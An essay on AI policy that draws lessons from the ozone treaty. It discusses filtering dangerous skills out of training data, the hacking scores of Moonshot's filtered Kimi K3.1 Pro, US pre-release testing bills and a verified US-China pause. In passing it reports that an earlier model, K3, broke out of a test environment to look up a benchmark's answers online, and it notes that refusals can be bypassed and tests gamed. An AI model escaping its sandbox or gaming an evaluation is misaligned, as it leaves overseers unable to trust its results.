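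Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests, had no equally good replacement on some crops. The Montreal Protocol has listed it since 1992, and rich countries later agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no technically and economically feasible alternative. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had none. For 2005, the other members allowed the United States to keep using more than a third of what it had used in 1991. Fumigating cargo against pests remained exempt.

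Under one treaty, chemicals with good replacements nearly disappeared on schedule, while one without them kept a large exemption. Politics may explain part of the difference, because a fairly small group of growers had a lot to lose and could organise easily. But the exemption depended on a test of whether substitutes existed, which at least allowed the rule to tighten. American use shrank over the following decade as growers found other methods.

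When governments sign an agreement, they need either a substitute or a credible expectation of one. For CFCs, outsiders could check the basis for that expectation. Chemists had known the candidate molecules on paper for decades, and several large companies had the skill to develop them and had given a date for doing so. Known methods could also largely meet the first target. A proposed rule that lacks all of these will probably lead to a treaty without cuts, like the climate convention, or a rule full of exemptions.

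### What could replace a restricted AI system

When a rule restricts a dangerous AI system, its users will look for a substitute, and a specialised system could be one. A hospital that wants help reading scans could use a system trained only on scans, which would know nothing about hacking or viruses. Specialised systems are less convenient, because a company would need many of them, and they cannot replace a general system where the dangerous skill is part of the work. For example, a system trained to write software will learn a good deal about how software breaks.

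The other candidate is a general system without the dangerous skills. Developers can try to produce one by filtering out training data that teaches those skills. This is more promising than training a system to refuse dangerous requests, since users can often get around a refusal.

The results are best where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents reduced the unwanted skills just as much and harmed other skills less. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The method became more effective as models grew, which suggests it might work at the frontier.

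*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether people could restore the knowledge that a filter had removed. The filtered model, which had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), remained resistant through 10,000 steps of further training on material meant to restore that knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and modify them.

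According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering enormous data sets is expensive, makes mistakes in what it removes, and can damage the quality of the rest. The report also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an open question for filtering, because attacking and defending computer systems take such similar skills.

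### How much hacking skill Moonshot removed

The Chinese company Moonshot provided a large test in October 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The Indian Express) explains that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, so comparing the two shows the effect of the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

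| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released model was a cheap substitute for customers who wanted a programming assistant, because they gave up little performance by using it. It scored 65.7% on a demanding test of AI coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

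The filter also achieved little. The released model solved 81% of hacking tasks, about a tenth fewer than the 90.5% solved by the unfiltered version, whereas switching from one of the main CFCs to HCFC-22 removes about 95% of the ozone damage per kilogram. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.2 points without the filter, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. An attacker with a downloaded model can try again or pick another target, so the doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, offers less protection than it suggests.

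Other tests give similar results. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, published a table in which K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100. Its predecessor had scored 32% in an assessment published by NIST, the American standards agency. So K3.1 Pro is well behind the best closed model but far ahead of what was freely available a few months earlier. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis also ranked it the strongest open-weight model on hacking and found that it refused no requests on safety grounds.

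Moonshot says that better coding data also made the model better at hacking. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of dangerous skills but does not stop it while general coding keeps improving. Another possible reason is that the model, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is K3 with much more training on top, so the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning, as in the medical experiments, might have done more. Even so, a model that can find a flaw to fix it can usually find one to exploit it, and no filter can easily remove one ability and keep the other.

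A cautious release also does little good while a more dangerous model is equally easy to get. DeepSeek's rival model, which anyone can download, did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. Security researchers reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, which is far too much for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent a large enough machine.

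### Whether a rule could induce better substitutes

The ozone history suggests that a binding rule might start a search for better ways to remove dangerous skills from AI models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from environmental cases that performance standards drive breakthroughs and that well-designed AI rules could do the same. Dugoua's evidence supports this for CFC refrigerants. But the aerosol ban, which firms could meet with what they already had, produced no visible research, so an AI rule that developers can meet with existing methods may not start that search.

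China may soon provide a test. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and "world-leading" language models could also face restrictions abroad. In the following weeks Tencent released a model with reduced hacking functions, and Alibaba released its new flagship model without publishing the weights.

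The draft rule may not be the cause of all this. Moonshot published its model only about a week after the proposal appeared, and removing data from training takes longer than that, so Moonshot must have decided earlier. It may have expected the rule, or it may have reacted to the criticism in August, when K3 broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In the ozone case, the rise in patents took two to three years to become clear, so a few weeks of announcements in China are very weak evidence of whether the rule will lead to better filtering.

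It also matters which companies a rule covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules on the adapting company alone can make the resulting system less safe. Strong enough rules on both can improve safety and performance together, because each company can then rely on the other to do its share. This finding is theoretical, but it counts against regulating only how businesses use AI and hoping that developers will supply safer models.

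Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability. That aim would make a poor rule, because the ceiling would rise every time a closed model improved. K3.1 Pro stayed behind the best closed models and still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. The ozone treaty measured cuts from a fixed 1986 level. An AI rule could likewise set a fixed maximum score on a hacking test, though regulators would need to keep the test secret and replace it as developers learned to game it.

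A rule would also have to make the safer product worth selling, as limits on CFCs did for DuPont's substitutes. Moonshot cannot charge extra for a filtered model while unfiltered ones are free. Governments could create a market for filtered models by barring models above the limit, including those from countries that have not joined the agreement, from cloud services and government contracts. This would serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions in the ozone agreement.

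Barrett's advice to split a problem up seems right for AI, because the prospects for substitutes differ so much by skill. For biological weapons, published experiments show a workable way to keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model. Most customers would not miss it, and the few researchers who need it could get an exemption. The largest doubt is whether the method works at scale, since K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the model in *Deep Ignorance*. For hacking, the best-documented attempt to remove the skill left most of it in place. A rule there would have to depend for now on restricting access, as Anthropic does by offering its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive work. Restricted access is more like the ozone treaty's exemption for essential uses than a substitute, and it leaves out smaller defenders, who Moonshot says benefit from open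 models.

The gradual approach that worked for CFCs also carries a risk specific to open-weight models. A CFC factory that closes stops adding to the damage, so starting with a weak limit in 1987 and tightening it in 1990 allowed only three years of extra emissions. But people can go on copying a published model after the limit tightens. Governments can start with a modest limit for models that companies run on their own computers, because the companies can withdraw those models if the rule changes. For open weights, the first limit has to be strict enough that governments can accept every model released under it.

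## Which interactions matter most for a proposed AI rule

An American law could require outside tests before a company releases a frontier model. A pause would go further, with the United States and China both stopping frontier development and each checking that the other had stopped. The same few companies and rivalry with China affect both proposals, but different conditions are likely to make them fail.

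### Where the two proposals stand

Some testing before release already happens without a law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to develop a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless described the administration's unpublished framework as licensing in all but name. The companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

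Several bills would require testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
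| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency, for 30 to 60 days | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations, unless it misses its deadline |

Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The SAFE AI Act also has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy praises the act for leaving states room to set their own safeguards. But lawmakers have no clear consensus on what a final law should include, and Trump has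 bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

A verified pause is much further off. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

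The understanding on military AI between Trump and Xi requires little of either government, because it limits one use of AI and doesn't restrict development. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that Washington was tightening China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The push to halt development comes from campaigners. The Associated Press reports that a group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

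### Which obstacle people think is decisive

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, expects any global limit on developing more capable AI to fail, for three reasons. First, outsiders cannot observe AI development as they can a uranium enrichment plant. Second, governments keep agreements when they lose little by doing so and break them when they would lose a lot, and AI brings military power as well as wealth. Third, holding back AI, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, means giving up benefits such as better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery, so doctors and farmers will object.

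The argument about verification is the weakest of the three, at least for a pause. Koonin's example is training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, which looks like weather forecasting from the outside. That is probably true, but a pause would target the largest systems, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could verify rules on computation in data centres after five years of serious preparation. The argument is stronger for rules about what the computers are doing, since an inspector can count chips much more easily than find out what they are being used for.

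The point about good uses also needs updating. Koonin wrote in June that Americans who resist AI object overwhelmingly to how people use it and to its energy needs, not to frontier development. But in a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The poll doesn't show what they would give up to slow it down, so a long pause could still lose support.

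Koonin rejects release tests for a different reason, arguing that AI has too many risks and uses, and changes too quickly, for a test to establish that a model is safe. Koonin therefore doubts the law would do any good, since the government could enforce it perfectly and still miss the danger. Koonin's alternative is fairly close to the stronger bills. Companies would keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a government body could inspect them and require fixes. The main difference is that release would not wait for approval.

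Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, also doubt that great powers would accept verified limits, but on historical grounds. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without a substitute weapon. The ban on biological weapons doesn't count, because the major powers already had hydrogen bombs, which were a better deterrent. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted a technology that barely worked, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked viable.

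The interwar naval treaties are an awkward case for this claim, because battleships were among the most powerful weapons of their day. The 1922 treaty capped battleships but not the number of cruisers, so it fits the claim only if cruisers could do enough of a battleship's work. It also limited the number of ships more than it limited research, which makes it a closer precedent for a cap on chips than for a pause on development.

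In this argument, a substitute only has to leave a state about as safe as before. It can be as harmful as the thing it replaces, or more so, as the hydrogen bomb was. A safer chatbot may satisfy a hospital, but it does not help an army that fears its rival's next system. A pause therefore has to offer something to both customers and governments. Both countries could keep using the AI they already have, which may be enough for many customers, but this would reassure the governments only if each believed that the other was not secretly building something better.

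Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for non-proliferation, in which the powers that have a technology stop it from spreading and agree on norms for using it. This requires much less of those powers, because they keep their lead and can track goods that cross borders without inspecting one another's laboratories. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

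Non-proliferation would leave the United States and China free to race, so we can learn little from its record about whether they would accept a pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough if the temptation to take dangerous risks fell as AI improved, much as an extra warhead was worth little to a superpower that could already retaliate after any attack. If the temptation stays high, keeping other countries out would reduce the number of racers but not make the race safe.

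They are more hopeful about domestic law. National standards can govern how firms deploy AI, and firms are easier to punish than states, but the standards weaken when countries gain by cutting corners in a race. Koonin similarly holds that domestic oversight creates accountability at home but cannot control development elsewhere. Koonin also warns that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its models openly, so a testing law would be easiest to enforce on companies with strong reasons to stay in the United States.

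People who follow the bills in Congress name more ordinary obstacles. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government also makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### A worked example

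A simple model can show how these obstacles might combine. Every figure in it is invented, and each runs from 0 to 1. The chance that the parties adopt a rule and it holds is

a × v

where a is the chance that the rule gets past industry opposition and v is the chance that the parties keep it. Let

a = 1 − c·s·(1 − u)

v = 1 − r(1 − m)

Here c is industrial concentration, s is commercial stakes, u is the quality of the substitute, r is rivalry between the parties that have to obey, and m is the chance of detecting cheating in time. Opposition is strong only if a few firms dominate and they have a lot to lose. A good substitute weakens it. Rivalry does harm only to the extent that cheating goes undetected.

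In this example, c and s are 0.9, u is 0.1 and m is 0.3 for both proposals, so a = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271 for both. For the pause, r is 0.9 because the parties are rival powers, so v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37 and the product of a and v is 0.10. For the law, r is 0.2 because the companies answer to one government, which raises v to 0.86 and the product to 0.23.

| Invented chance of adoption and survival | Pause | Law |
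|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Better detection (m rises to 0.8) | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Better substitute (u rises to 0.6) | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.65 |

For the pause, better detection alone adds 0.12 and a better substitute alone adds 0.15. Together they add 0.45, which is 0.18 more than the sum of the separate gains. This difference is the interaction, and it equals the rise in a (0.405) times the rise in v (0.45). For the law, v can rise by only 0.10, so the interaction is 0.04 and nearly all the improvement comes from the substitute.

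In this formula, cutting the stakes raises a, just as improving the substitute does. If s fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and u stayed at 0.1, a would rise to 0.676. This matters for how Congress writes the law. Using the same stakes for both proposals underrates a law that only requires tests, since tests cost a frontier company very little compared with its sales. With s at 0.2, that law's chance is 0.72. Adding the power to block a model raises the stakes again.

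Multiplying a and v assumes that whether a rule is adopted and whether the parties keep it are independent, which may not be true. A bad enough accident could frighten companies into accepting a pause and governments into keeping it. The more the same circumstances lead to both adoption and compliance, the higher the chance of getting both, up to the smaller of a and v.

| Invented chance, using the smaller of a and v | Pause | Law |
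|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Better detection | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Better substitute | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Two conclusions still hold after the change. The pause needs both improvements, which together add 0.41 here, compared with 0.10 when added separately. Better detection helps the law little or not at all.

Other results depend on the formula. Under the starting conditions, multiplication makes the law more than twice as likely to succeed as the pause, but taking the smaller number makes them equally likely. Better detection alone more than doubles the pause's chance under multiplication but adds nothing when we take the smaller number, because industry opposition is already the tighter limit. It is also unclear which improvement the pause needs first. If the substitute could reach only 0.4, multiplication would slightly favour detection alone over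 the substitute alone, by 0.22 to 0.19, but taking the smaller number would still favour the substitute, by 0.37 to 0.27.

### What the formulas leave out

Concentration can only hurt in the formula for a, so the formula cannot represent a leading firm that favours a rule. Amodei has asked for outside tests and a government power to block models, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams reports. For Anthropic, s seems high for the pause and may be close to zero, or negative, for the law.

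A better version lets s run from −1, for a rule that greatly increases the leading firms' profits, to 1, for a rule that greatly reduces them:

a = ½ × [1 − c·s·(1 − u)]

With s at 0.9 and u at 0.1, raising concentration from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts a from 0.42 to 0.14. With s at −0.5, the same rise lifts a from 0.55 to 0.70. The effect of concentration reverses, as the DuPont case suggests, but the model still gets DuPont wrong. A substitute that the firm sells should increase its gain from the rule, but in the model it reduces that gain. A single value of s also hides any disagreement among the firms.

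Rivalry may also strengthen lobbying. In the formulas, r measures only rivalry between the parties that have to obey, which is low for an American law. But the law's opponents argue that it would help China, and the rivalry with China is equally strong under every proposal. If this argument made industry opposition a fifth stronger, the law's value of a would fall from 0.27 to 0.13 and its chance of success from 0.23 to 0.11. Better tests would not answer the argument, because they would not show what Chinese companies were doing.

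For the pause, the same link could make verification more valuable, because the pause would bind China too. If credible checks removed a third of industry opposition, better detection alone would raise a to 0.51 and the pause's chance to 0.42, instead of the 0.22 in the table. Even if the chance is taken as the smaller of a and v, it would rise from 0.27 to 0.51. So the result that verification alone gains nothing holds only if verification has no effect on lobbying, and it probably does have one.

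The formulas also ignore how much good a rule does. Suppose a law that only requires tests prevents a quarter as much harm as a law with the power to block. Multiplying by the chances of success gives 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18 for tests alone and 0.23 × 1 = 0.23 for the power to block, so the law with the power to block is expected to prevent more harm even though it is less likely to survive. If Koonin is right about how much tests miss, a quarter may be too high.

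Finally, the numbers apply to a single moment, while the conditions keep changing. Gan's pause gets harder to check as computing power grows. A domestic law could make it easier to check by teaching officials what to look for. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill that would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. That knowledge could help inspectors recognise a secret programme during a later pause, if China let them in.

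### Questions to ask of any AI rule

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, inspections are not worth designing if one of the parties doesn't want the rule.

1. What exactly must each party do? A single bill can contain several rules. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before release, and it would also let CAISI make companies keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The tests can work whatever China does. The limits on growth would slow only American companies, so they would run into the same rivalry as a pause, with no treaty to bind the other side. Each duty needs its own answers to the remaining questions.

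2. Would every party whose consent the rule needs still want it if all the others complied? If not, the rule has to ask for something else, or offer something in return, before anyone thinks about inspectors. For the law, the consent most obviously missing is Trump's. For the pause it is probably that of both governments, since each wants to lead.

3. Would the leading firms earn more under the rule than they expect to earn if they defeat it, and do they agree with one another? If they would all earn less, they will probably resist together. Lawmakers can look for a version that one large firm already meets, or cut the cost of complying.

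4. What would people use instead? The answer may differ between customers and armed forces, and a pause needs a good answer for both.

5. Could others detect cheating and respond before it paid off? Emery-Xu and colleagues divide this into the time it takes to discover a violation, the time the cheater needs to break out, and what others could do to stop it in between. They also advise simple limits, since a ban on all computing above a set level is easier to check than a rule that separates good uses from bad ones. Under a testing law, the likely cheater is a company that uses an untested model internally, which evaluators in the building have a fair chance of noticing.

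6. What would the inspectors learn besides whether the party was complying? Companies worry about trade secrets and governments about military ones. A domestic law can punish an evaluator who leaks. Between the United States and China, no court could do that.

7. If the rule collapsed, who would be worse off than if it had never existed? If Congress repealed a testing law, the companies would have lost some months of sales. If a pause collapsed, the leader might have lost its lead, and it will want to know before signing how quickly it could restart.

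8. Would the rule take effect in time? The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the rest would wait 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing independent testers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A pause would take longer to prepare. If Harack and colleagues are right about the five years, two governments that want to be able to verify one by the end of 2031 would have to start work this winter.
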